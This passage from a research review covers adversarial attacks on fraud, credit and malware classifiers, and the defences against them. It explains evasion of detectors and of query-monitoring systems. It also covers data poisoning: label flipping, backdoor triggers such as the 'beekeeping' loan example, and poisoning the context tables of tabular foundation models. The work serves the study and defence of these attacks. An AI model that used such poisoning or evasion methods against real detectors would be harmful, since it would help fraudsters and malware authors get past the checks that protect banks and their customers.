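Clipping had little chance of stopping the attack, because it changes only values more than three standard deviations from the mean, while the attack moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of the attacker's changes therefore pass through. Clipping may also do harm, because unusually large values are often a sign of fraud and clipping makes them look more normal. That would explain the drop on Sparkov from 0.501 to 0.326.

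The ensemble's results are harder to explain. Its performance collapsed on IEEE-CIS, where freezing features had left the neural network almost unharmed. Zeng and colleagues advise reading this column as a comparison between models rather than a test of a defence. The result is at least a reason not to assume that combining several models is safer than using one.

### What the benchmark leaves out

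FraudBench's three runs are too few for its dataset of anonymised card payments, where fraud is rarest. The benchmark samples a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that sample, which leaves about 5,700 card payments, only about ten of them fraudulent. With so few frauds, the undefended network's PR-AUC under attack varied widely between runs, averaging 0.598 with a standard deviation of 0.262. The differences between defences on this dataset could easily be due to chance.

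The budget is measured in standard deviations, not money. Letting every feature move by a tenth of its standard deviation treats all changes as equally difficult, even though a thief can easily type a different amount but must wait six months to make an account look six months older. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a stress test and leave budgets based on cost and profit to future work.

FraudBench also splits its records at random rather than by date, so a model may train on frauds that happened after the ones in its test set. A deployed detector has to catch frauds newer than its training data, and the malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues attacked became easier to evade as they aged. A fraud benchmark could check for the same effect by training on early payments, attacking later ones, and repeating the test after each retraining.

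The results for black-box attacks give running times of eight seconds to 13 minutes, but no limit on queries. Time hardly matters to a card thief, but queries use up cards. FRAUD-RLA's results are more useful in this respect because they show how success changes with the number of attempts.

The count of valid attacks also doesn't measure how much an attacker would earn, because an altered application for a $1,000 loan counts as much as one for $35,000. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) measures something closer to this, the effect of an attack on a lender's expected loss. The expected loss on each loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the lender would lose, times the amount owed. A $10,000 loan with a 5% chance of default and a 60% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $300. Small changes to a credit model's records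 lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.735 to about 0.66 and raised the expected loss of the whole portfolio by about 5%.

That figure is the lender's loss, which can differ greatly from the attacker's profit. Baviskar also assumes an attacker who wants any error, including classifying good borrowers as risky, whereas a real fraudster wants one particular loan. In 2018, Mead and colleagues had already rewarded an agent according to the money it earned, though against a very weak detector. Researchers have tried attacks with frozen features, limited attempts, ageing detectors and a financial reward, but mostly in separate experiments.

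### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, will make robustness a legal requirement for some classifiers. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by which measures.

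Article 15 covers both attacks that concern a fraud team. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control both attempts to manipulate the training data and inputs designed to make the model err. If a system continues to learn while in use, its developers must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

The article does not set a minimum score or specify a test, and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. In principle, a lender could test its credit model under protocol B, find four valid attacks, and present this result as evidence of robustness.

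Most payment-fraud detectors are not subject to these duties. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Recital 58 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, words the exception slightly more narrowly, exempting systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services.

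In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with a narrow interpretation of the exception. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), fraud detection has to be the system's main purpose. A bank would therefore have trouble relying on the exception if it used one model to judge both whether a loan application was honest and whether the applicant could repay. The exception doesn't cover money laundering checks, but DLA Piper notes that those systems usually fall outside the creditworthiness category. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

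Other fraud detectors do count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that flags suspicious claims for public benefits. Such a system is high-risk even if an official investigates each flagged claim, because a flag can delay or stop somebody's payments. Life and health insurers have no fraud exception either. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that assesses or prices life or health insurance risks stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

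The Lending Club task is the only one of FraudBench's four that resembles a use the Act treats as high-risk. The undefended network also did worst on this task against a realistic attacker.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The duties will apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

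Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

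## Defences against evasion

Article 15 of the AI Act calls for measures against manipulated inputs but doesn't specify any. Researchers have tested measures that aim to block evasion techniques that already work, reduce the attacker's control over the features that matter for classification, limit the classifier outputs the attacker can learn from, or change the classifier over time.

### Training on attacks

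Adversarial training goes after the tricks that already work, by adding them to the training data with their correct labels. Its standard objective is:

min<sub>φ</sub> E [ max<sub>x′ ∈ Δ(x)</sub> L(f<sub>φ</sub>(x′), y) ]

Here *x* is a training example, *y* is its correct label, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions that the attacker could produce. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the classifier *f* is. The inner part searches for the altered version with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters, φ, to minimise the average (E) of that highest loss over the training examples.

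Nobody can find the exact worst case for a real program, so defenders harden classifiers with the best attack they have. McFadden and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters. They gave REPLICANT full access to seven Android detectors, since a defender has that access. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new agent against the detector, added all the evasions it had found to the training data, and retrained the detector. They also hardened the same detectors with APG, which always makes the change that lowers the score most and was the best earlier attack in their evasion tests.

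| Detector trained on attacks by | REPLICANT's success | APG's success | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean. Without any hardening, it was 80.4%.

Detectors trained on APG, the weaker attack, were more than six times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. APG reuses a small set of changes, so a detector can learn to recognise those and little else. The random forest hardened against APG let through 8% of APG's attacks but 77% of REPLICANT's. Training on REPLICANT's attacks gave broader protection, except that the HCC detector still let through 51% of APG's attacks.

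Hardening lowered F1 by an average of 5.6 points in the first month, but one detector lost 18 points and another lost nothing. Over three years, both the hardened detectors and the originals did poorly on ordinary malware, though the hardened ones did slightly better (29.5% against 26.7%), possibly because the extra variants prepared them a little for new malware.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training a Windows malware detector against a gradient attack gave it no protection against MalGuise, an attack that rewrites a program's control flow. Training against MalGuise likewise left the detector fully vulnerable to the gradient attack.

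When hardening a detector, the set of permitted changes matters as much as the attack. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the changes available to REPLICANT. An attacker limited to that half then succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time, so the hardening gave almost no protection against the other changes.

In finance, adversarial training was the best defence that Zeng and colleagues tested on data with realistic rules, and Baviskar found that it recovered much of the performance a credit model lost under attack. Both studies tested their models against attacks similar to those used in training, which are easier to defend against than unfamiliar ones.

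### Ordinary updates wear the protection away

A detector also has to keep up with new malware. In active learning, people label the cases the detector is least certain about, and the detector learns from those labels. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors this way with 400 apps a month. Throughout, they attacked the detectors with policies that REPLICANT had learned at the start.

| Detector | Average F1 over three years | White-box attacker's success | Label-only attacker's success |
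|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, then updated with fresh attacks | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled F1 but let about a fifth of the old attacks through again, because the new training examples included no attacks. Robust active learning, the remedy in the last row, runs one round of REPLICANT on each month's malware and adds the resulting evasions to that month's training examples.

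The last row probably overstates how well the remedy works, because a real attacker would also keep learning, while these policies never changed. In the earlier hardening test, the success rate was 9.9%, not 0.1%. Still, the last two rows show that testing a hardened model's robustness before an update is a poor guide to its robustness afterward. A bank that updates its detector every day would have to run both the attack and the test much more often than these researchers did.

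### Features the attacker can't set

Adversarial training leaves the attacker free to look for changes the defender hasn't thought of. A detector that relies on features the attacker can't alter doesn't have this problem. For example, in the FRAUD-RLA experiments on simulated payments, only 28% of the agent's payments got past the random forest when the agent couldn't set the customer and terminal aggregates.

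Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tried this deliberately on Windows malware. They chose 40 features, such as the number of imported functions, that are hard to change, or at least to reduce, without the program's source code. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They ran eight attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught.

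With EMBER, boosted trees had a ROC-AUC of 97.5% and withstood every attack on 75% of the files. With the 40 features, their ROC-AUC fell to 92.3%, but they withstood every attack on 99% of the files. A random forest's ROC-AUC fell less, from 96.2% to 94.6%, while the share of files on which it withstood every attack rose from 81% to 98.5%.

An expert had to pick those 40 features, but software can make a similar selection from examples of attacks by dropping every feature whose value an attack lowered. Boosted trees trained on the remaining EMBER features withstood all the attacks, with a ROC-AUC of 93.8%. Adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks but kept the ROC-AUC at 97.6%, nearly four points higher. Automatic selection can also leave in vulnerable features if none of the example attacks lowered them.

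The equivalent for a bank is to rely more on account history and less on payment details. This would presumably work worst for new customers, who have no history.

### Features that count in one direction

Malware authors can add code more safely than they can remove it, so many features can change in only one direction. A malware score is monotone if it never falls when a feature rises. If every feature can only rise, an attacker cannot lower a monotone score by adding code.

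The idea also works for some bank features. In the earlier example, a thief added three transfers of €1 to bring a week's average down from €175 to about €100. Extra transfers can lower an average, but not the week's total, its number of transfers or its largest transfer. If a classifier used only those three features, and a higher value could only raise the fraud score, it would have scored the padded week at least as high as the original. It wouldn't stop the thief from stealing a smaller amount, because the thief can lower the amount as well as raise it.

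Gimenez and colleagues proved that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. Those features are hard to find. When they applied a monotone neural network to EMBER, it withstood attack on only 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. Some EMBER features are proportions, which fall when the attacker adds something else.

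Monotone detectors lose accuracy because harmless features can't count in a program's favour. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an early version lost 13% of the detection rate. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the loss with a detector called MalSets.

Many Android detectors in effect add up a contribution from each feature. If one malicious feature adds 5 to the score and each harmless feature subtracts 1, an attacker can cancel the malicious one by adding five harmless ones. MalSets instead converts each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the highest value across all features in each position. Adding features can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maximums with no negative weights, so adding features cannot lower it.

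Herzog and colleagues tried five attacks, one of which used full knowledge of the model, and allowed each to add up to 100 pieces of code per app. None of them made MalSets miss an app it had previously detected. Without the restriction on the weights, the strongest attack succeeded 96.5% of the time. The table shows how much the restriction worsened performance on unaltered apps.

| Detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
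|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Drebin (weighted sum) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |

A fifth of F1 is a lot to lose if few attackers adapt. Herzog and colleagues also ran two tests in which the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining. MalSets's F1 stayed at 38.4%, while that of its unrestricted version fell to 36.7% in one test and 30.3% in the other. If the unrestricted version's F1 fell in proportion to the share of malware that attackers altered, MalSets would be the better choice only when that share was above roughly 85% in the first test or 54% in the second.

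The guarantee covers additions only. An attacker who finds a way to remove malicious features without breaking the program can still lower the score.

### Fewer answers

A bank can give a learning attacker less informative feedback by using the same message for every refusal, but this slows learning only modestly. Suppose a fraudster is choosing between a pattern that passes 40% of the time and one that passes 80%. If one payment in ten also fails for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of funds, the observed success rates fall to 36% and 72%. Telling the patterns apart then takes only about a third more attempts than if the bank explained each refusal.

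Delaying the classifier's answers could be a stronger defence, because a fraudster who waits a week for each answer may face a new model by then. But a shop needs an answer at the checkout, so the bank can delay only its decision to block the card, and the fraudster can keep using the card in the meantime.

How much a rate limit helps depends on how the attacker learns. FRAUD-RLA needs hundreds or thousands of real payments, so a limit on attempts could stop it. REPLICANT learns on a surrogate, so a limit of 20 submissions per file had little effect on it. An antivirus maker also can't enforce a limit on a copy of its product that the attacker runs in private.

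A defender who sees the queries can look for signs of probing. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note that a defender can easily disrupt attacks that rely on the classifier's scores by rounding the scores or adding noise. Attacks that use only the classifier's decisions may need tens of thousands of queries, most of them very similar. A stateful detector records past queries and looks for this similarity.

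Attackers have found several ways around detectors that look for similar queries. The first version compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a later detector, compares short fingerprints of each query with those of all earlier queries from any account. OARS, an adaptive attack, defeats similarity checks by adding enough random variation to each query, and Lee and colleagues found a less demanding way to make similar queries look different to Blacklight. Lowering the similarity needed for an alarm would catch more of these attacks, but it would also flag more innocent users, such as someone submitting frames from a security camera.

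Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks for dependence between the model's outputs over time. An attacker creates this dependence by choosing each query based on the model's previous answer, and Lee and colleagues don't expect it from innocent queries. On images, the two checks together caught every attack sequence, including those from OARS, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of innocent sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier method.

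Even a 6% false alarm rate would be far too high for a bank. If one sequence of payments in 1,000 were a probe, the bank would get about 60 false alarms for each real one. Payments also have few fields, and honest customers often repeat them almost exactly, such as when they buy the same lunch every day. A rule written by He and colleagues looks for fraudsters who lower the amount after repeated rejections. It is probably closer to what would work, though it catches only one known tactic.

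### Moving the target

Defenders can also hinder a learning attacker by repeatedly changing the detector. In 2018, Mead and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested the simplest version of this defence, which keeps the model but changes its threshold. While their simulated fraudster worked through 200 stolen cards, the researchers either kept the threshold fixed or reset it at random after every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards. They chose thresholds from the narrow range where the detector neither blocked nor accepted everything.

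They measured the share of the available profit that the fraudster captured, counting the loss of a $50 card as zero. A fraudster who made $50 when the best policy would have made $125 captured (50 + 50) / (125 + 50), or 57%. With a fixed threshold, the fraudster soon found the best policy and kept to it. The captured share fell as the threshold changed more often, up to once every 16 cards, but more frequent changes made no further difference.

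The simulated fraudster was poorly suited to changing thresholds because it judged each choice by its average result over all the cards so far, which gave old results as much weight as new ones. A fraudster who gave more weight to recent cards would probably have adapted faster. Mead and colleagues also didn't report how many genuine customers the changing thresholds would have blocked.

Later designs change the model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines the decisions of a pool of models and renews the pool periodically, so that whatever an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. This assumes that the new models have different weaknesses from the old ones, and evidence from malware detection casts doubt on that. REPLICANT's policies still worked well against models of another type or from another training year. They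 did worse when the features changed, but changing the features every month is much harder than changing the model.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked several rotating detectors. Their black-box attacker submits a small set of programs, in some tests no more than 100, and uses the detector's predictions to train several kinds of surrogate model. The attacker then submits only altered programs that fool a large share of the surrogates, since these are likely to fool whichever model the detector uses next. The attack achieved high evasion rates on both Android and Windows. Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker could work out from the predictions that a detector was rotating, and sometimes how it rotated.

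Some defences randomise how they classify each query. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) proposes splitting a model into sub-models that use different features and using a random few of them for each query. But an attacker may keep resubmitting a file until the detector misses it, which Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a random detector catches a file with probability *p* each time, it catches the file *N* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 90%, the chance of catching all of ten attempts is only 35%. A detector without randomness gives the same result every time, so resubmitting the same file doesn't help the attacker.

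When Lucas and colleagues then removed the randomness from three image defences, two stayed about as robust as before. The third's robustness fell from 88% to 67%, but recovered fully when the defence cycled through three fixed patterns of noise. Most of the protection evidently came from other parts of the design. The argument applies best where attackers can easily repeat an attempt, as with malware, and less well to a card thief who needs a new card each time.

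### Proofs for decision trees

Apart from monotone detectors, these defences are supported only by tests, and a stronger attack could still defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Boosted trees and random forests, which banks often use, allow such proofs, though some of the proofs are slow to compute.

A decision tree divides all possible records into boxes and gives one answer for each box. To certify a record, a program checks whether any box within the attacker's reach has a different answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that for one tree this check takes time proportional to the tree's size. An ensemble's output depends on one box from every tree, and the number of combinations quickly becomes enormous. For ensembles, they therefore computed a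 distance within which the prediction cannot change, though the exact limit may be larger.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains trees so that the thresholds different trees apply to the same feature are far apart. Suppose one tree splits payments at €200 and another at €210. An attacker who can change the amount by €20 might cross both thresholds at once. If the second tree splits at €300 instead, the attacker can cross only one, so a program can analyse the trees separately. The restriction reduces accuracy by a limited amount. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method to boosted trees, with a training program built on the widely used LightGBM library. Its verifier checks these trees up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods check ordinary boosted trees.

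The weakness of these guarantees is that they only cover changes up to a stated limit. A proof that changing the amount by up to €20 won't alter the classifier's decision is little use if a thief can just as easily change it by €200. Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection to most certified malware detectors. The guarantee for MalSets is more useful here because it holds for any number of additions.

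### Blocked fraud and blocked customers

Many of these defences also change how many genuine customers the bank turns away. Baviskar writes the total cost of errors at a threshold τ as:

Cost(τ) = *c*<sub>FP</sub> × FP(τ) + *c*<sub>FN</sub> × FN(τ)

FP is the number of genuine payments blocked, FN is the number of frauds missed, and each *c* is the cost of one such error. If a missed fraud costs €100 and a blocked genuine payment costs €10, the bank should block any payment whose probability of fraud is above 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%.

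The same formula gives a rough idea of when a defence is worth having. At its middle threshold, the invented model from the start catches 60 of 100 frauds and blocks 90 genuine payments, which costs €4,900 at these prices. If every fraudster adapted, it might catch only 30, and the cost would rise to €7,900. A hardened model might catch 55 whether or not fraudsters adapt, but block 120 genuine payments, at a cost of €5,700. The hardened model is then cheaper only if at least 27% of the frauds come from people who adapt. If a blocked customer costs €30 instead of €10, that figure rises to 47%. A bank would struggle to estimate this share, because its detector misses the fraudsters who adapt successfully.

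## How poisoned training data changes a classifier

Most defences against evasion rely on the training data being uncorrupted. A poisoner corrupts that data, so the defender's own training produces a faulty classifier.

### Choosing data for someone else to fit

In adversarial training, the defender solves the outer problem and the attacker the inner one. Poisoning reverses the order. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, describe an attack on one chosen case as a problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation:

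min<sub>P</sub> ℓ(ŵ; x, y′) subject to ŵ ∈ argmin<sub>w</sub> L(w; C ∪ P)

*C* is the clean training data, *P* is the attacker's poisoned data and *w* stands for the model's parameters. *L* measures how badly a model fits the whole training set, and ℓ measures how far the trained model ŵ is from giving the case *x* the label *y*′ that the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the poisoned records so that the model that best fits the clean and poisoned data together gives *x* the wrong label. An attacker with another aim, such as getting a whole class of inputs accepted, changes only the outer objective.

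The attacker can't set ŵ directly. Checking a candidate set of poisoned records exactly would require training a new model on it, so practical attacks use approximations. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues mainly use gradient matching, which alters training examples so that a training step on them moves the model in nearly the same direction as a step on the chosen case with the wrong label. This works best when the attacker knows the model and the clean data, and success drops sharply when the attacker uses a surrogate.

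### Four ways to poison a loan model

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that sorts applicants into groups and approves a group if at least 75% of its past borrowers repaid. One group, self-employed people with less than two years of accounts, has 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid, so the lender turns down everyone in it.

An attacker could flip labels. Changing 15 of the group's 40 defaults to "repaid" raises the repayment rate to 75%, and the tree approves the whole group. The attacker needs access to the labels but not to the rest of the records. A dishonest employee or a firm that supplies repayment data might have that access.

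An attacker who can't change the labels can still add records that are correctly labelled but misleading. Accomplices could take out small loans in the same group and repay every one. They would need 60 loans to bring the group's repayment rate to 75% (120 of 160). Any customer can contribute such records, but 60 loans take much more time and money than 15 edits to a database. In research on images, the attacker usually makes slight changes to existing examples instead and leaves their correct labels in place.

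A backdoor links a trigger to the label the attacker wants. For example, the attacker might add 20 records that give "beekeeping equipment" as the purpose of the loan, all marked as repaid. If no genuine borrower has ever given that purpose, the tree can put these records in a group of their own, with a repayment rate of 100%. It then approves anyone who asks for a loan for beekeeping equipment, and its other decisions stay the same. The attacker has to get records with the trigger into the training data, usually with labels of their choice, and be able to put the trigger in a later application. The stated purpose of a loan can serve as a trigger because applicants write it themselves, unlike an entry in a credit bureau's files.

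Finally, the attacker may care about a single application. If the tree separates good risks from bad ones at an income of €30,000 and the applicant earns €29,500, changing the labels of the few borrowers with incomes in between may lower the threshold enough for the applicant to pass. The attacker can also move the threshold with correctly labelled records. Such an attack may need very little data, but the attacker must know the application in advance and have a good idea of how the model will treat it.

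The amount of clean data affects these attacks differently. If the group had 1,000 past borrowers and the same repayment rate, the attacker would need 150 flipped labels or 600 repaid loans, but the same 20 beekeeping records might still be enough for the backdoor.

### Random flips and a white square

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping and backdoors on three standard classifiers. They trained each on 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, in ten categories, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the pictures. To flip labels, they gave each randomly chosen picture a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a 3×3-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen pictures and gave them all the same label.

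The table shows accuracy on 2,000 unaltered test pictures. Backdoor success is the share of test pictures from other categories that the classifier put in the attacker's category after the square was added to them.

| Pictures | Classifier | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoored | Backdoor success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
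| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 96.7% |
| Clothes | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.7% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Clothes | Random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 99.2% |

(A linear SVM, like logistic regression, adds up a weight for each feature.)

The random forest lost less than one point of accuracy when a fifth of its training labels were wrong, but the backdoor worked on it almost every time. This is probably because random wrong labels cause different errors in different trees, which the votes of 100 trees average out, while the backdoored pictures all push the trees toward the same error. A team that monitored only ordinary accuracy might notice the wrong labels in the two linear models but would probably miss the backdoor in any of the three models.

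I wouldn't be accurate to call the forest robust to flipping in general, though, because a real attacker wouldn't flip labels at random.

An attacker would pick the labels that matter most and change them all in one direction, such as from "fraud" to "genuine". The backdoor test was also easy for the attacker, because even the lowest poisoning rate meant 400 poisoned pictures, and the trigger square sat in a corner that is nearly always blank.

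### How few labels decide one case

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many training labels an attacker must flip to change one prediction. The attacker can change only labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. In one case, flipping two of about 1,400 labels was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

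Finding the smallest number of labels to flip is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate a range. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. For the upper limit, they add a huge number of copies of the target with the label the attacker wants, train a classifier on the result, and count the original labels it contradicts, which are the ones to flip.

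| Data | Training records | Flips needed (average upper limit) | Share of records | Retrained model gave the wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The digits look much safer in the last column than they do from the flip count. The method guarantees that some linear classifier fits the flipped labels and misclassifies the target, but training may find a different classifier.

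The loan figure of 3,548 flips is probably too high. It counts every label that differs from the classifier's prediction, including those the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. If a linear model fits loan data poorly, many of these "flips" are ordinary errors, and a real attacker might need far fewer. The average lower limit for loans is 111, or about 1% of the records, so the range is very wide.

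Honest applicants can also use the calculation. Someone refused a loan could ask which few labels the refusal depended on, and contest the decision if any were wrong.

### Easy and hard targets

Attacks that use correctly labelled data also differ widely in how often they succeed, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues tried to make an image classifier mislabel each of 100 pictures of planes as each of nine other things. For each of these 900 attacks, they made imperceptible changes to 1% of the 50,000 training pictures, left the labels unchanged, and trained eight models from different random starting points. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them worked in all eight trials and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

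The difficulty of attacking a given picture was partly predictable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they labeled each test picture correctly throughout training. For pictures of planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on those the models had classified most consistently and 94% of the time on those classified least consistently. The final model's confidence was a poor predictor because it was very high for both easy and hard targets.

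Some of the easy targets hardly needed poisoning, because the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. This happened in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and label across all ten categories. A later comparison excluded these combinations.

The gap between easy and hard targets widened when the attacker poisoned less of the training set. For pictures of dogs, poisoning 1% of the set worked on nearly all targets of both kinds. Poisoning 0.1%, or 50 pictures, worked 66% of the time on the least consistently classified dogs and 26% of the time on the most consistently classified. Classification consistency didn't separate easy targets from hard ones on a second dataset with 200 categories and only 500 pictures in each, possibly because the models hadn't learned the task well enough.

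If the pattern holds for loans, borderline applicants' cases are the easiest to poison, so a lender could list them in advance and check them by hand. However, the attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the model's design, which few outsiders would know.

### Malware with borrowed labels

Because antivirus products often supply the labels for a malware detector's training data, an attacker can poison that data just by submitting malware those products miss. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper, studies such attacks with labels from either one antivirus product or 13 combined.

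 *Weaponizing Ground Truth* covers both directions: getting chosen malware accepted and getting chosen harmless programs blocked.

Košťál and Jureček simulated this route with the altered Windows malware they had generated. They added some of the altered files to the training data of a boosted-tree detector, labelled a varying share of them as harmless, and trained 99 versions on each of two collections. A clean detector missed 26.1% of other altered files in the first collection. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary files stayed at 99.6%, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

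The same files helped the defender when they were correctly labelled, because adding them amounted to adversarial training. In the first collection, the detector improved when at most about 10% of the added files were mislabelled, and got worse at 20% or more. In the second, more varied collection, it could tolerate roughly 20% mislabelled files.

The jump to 92.8% may be unusually large. The first collection contains many similar files, and the clean detector trained on it found only 28% of the malware in the second. The same attack programs also produced both the poisoning files and the test files, so the poisoned detector may have learned to treat the programs' traces as a sign of harmless software. If so, the traces worked much like a backdoor's trigger.

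*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025), an earlier study, found much weaker effects. Kozák and Jureček poisoned a detector with files from one attack program at a time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 62% of ordinary malware before poisoning and between 59% and 64% at 10% contamination. It was already weak before poisoning because it had only 2,000 training files.

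In a larger test that mixed files from several attack programs, Kozák and Jureček compared the effects of poisoning with altered malware and with harmless programs altered to look malicious. At 10% contamination, the detector caught 86.1% of malware after training on the altered malware and 83.9% after training on the altered harmless programs. Defenders who check only suspicious files for poison could therefore miss the altered harmless programs, which did slightly more damage.

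The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Kozák and Jureček apparently kept the files' true labels and measured detection of ordinary malware. Košťál and Jureček also found little change on ordinary files and saw damage only when they tested altered ones.

### Poisoning a table that the model reads

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL have already learned from many tables how labels tend to depend on features, so unlike XGBoost, they don't need training on each new dataset. To classify new rows, they take those rows and a table of labelled examples, called the context, as input and predict the labels without changing their parameters.

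An attacker who can alter the context doesn't have to wait for retraining or predict its effect. The parameters are fixed, so the two-level formula no longer has an inner problem. The poisoned rows affect the classifier as soon as they enter the table, and presumably stop affecting it when somebody removes them.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on two datasets of network traffic, where the task is to recognise attacks on computers. Each model got 2,000 labelled rows and classified 1,000 others, and the researchers repeated every test five times. They tried three ways to poison the context:

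- They relabelled some malicious rows as harmless.
- They added a trigger to some rows and labelled them as harmless.
- They changed nothing in any row but filled part of the table with genuine, correctly labelled rows that closely resembled the opposite class.

These are the results on the first dataset:

| Change to the context | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
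| 10 rows with a trigger (0.5%) | Triggered malicious rows accepted as harmless | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| 20% misleading genuine rows | Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the second dataset, ten rows with a trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time against both models.

A simple range check would catch the trigger, which set several features to ten standard deviations above their average. The finding that the genuine rows were harmless is also narrow, because Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing them, on tasks that were very easy for the models.

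XGBoost had a backdoor success rate of 0%, but this doesn't measure its robustness, because the researchers trained it on clean data as a control in the flipping and backdoor tests. They cite Pleiter and colleagues, who report strong backdoors in XGBoost when the attacker poisons its training data. XGBoost trained on the attacker's selection only in the test with genuine rows, and its accuracy barely changed there either.

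### Share or number

A few hundred poisoned records could affect a classifier that a bank trains on ten million records if the attack needs only a certain number of poisoned records, but they may be too few if it needs a certain share of the data.

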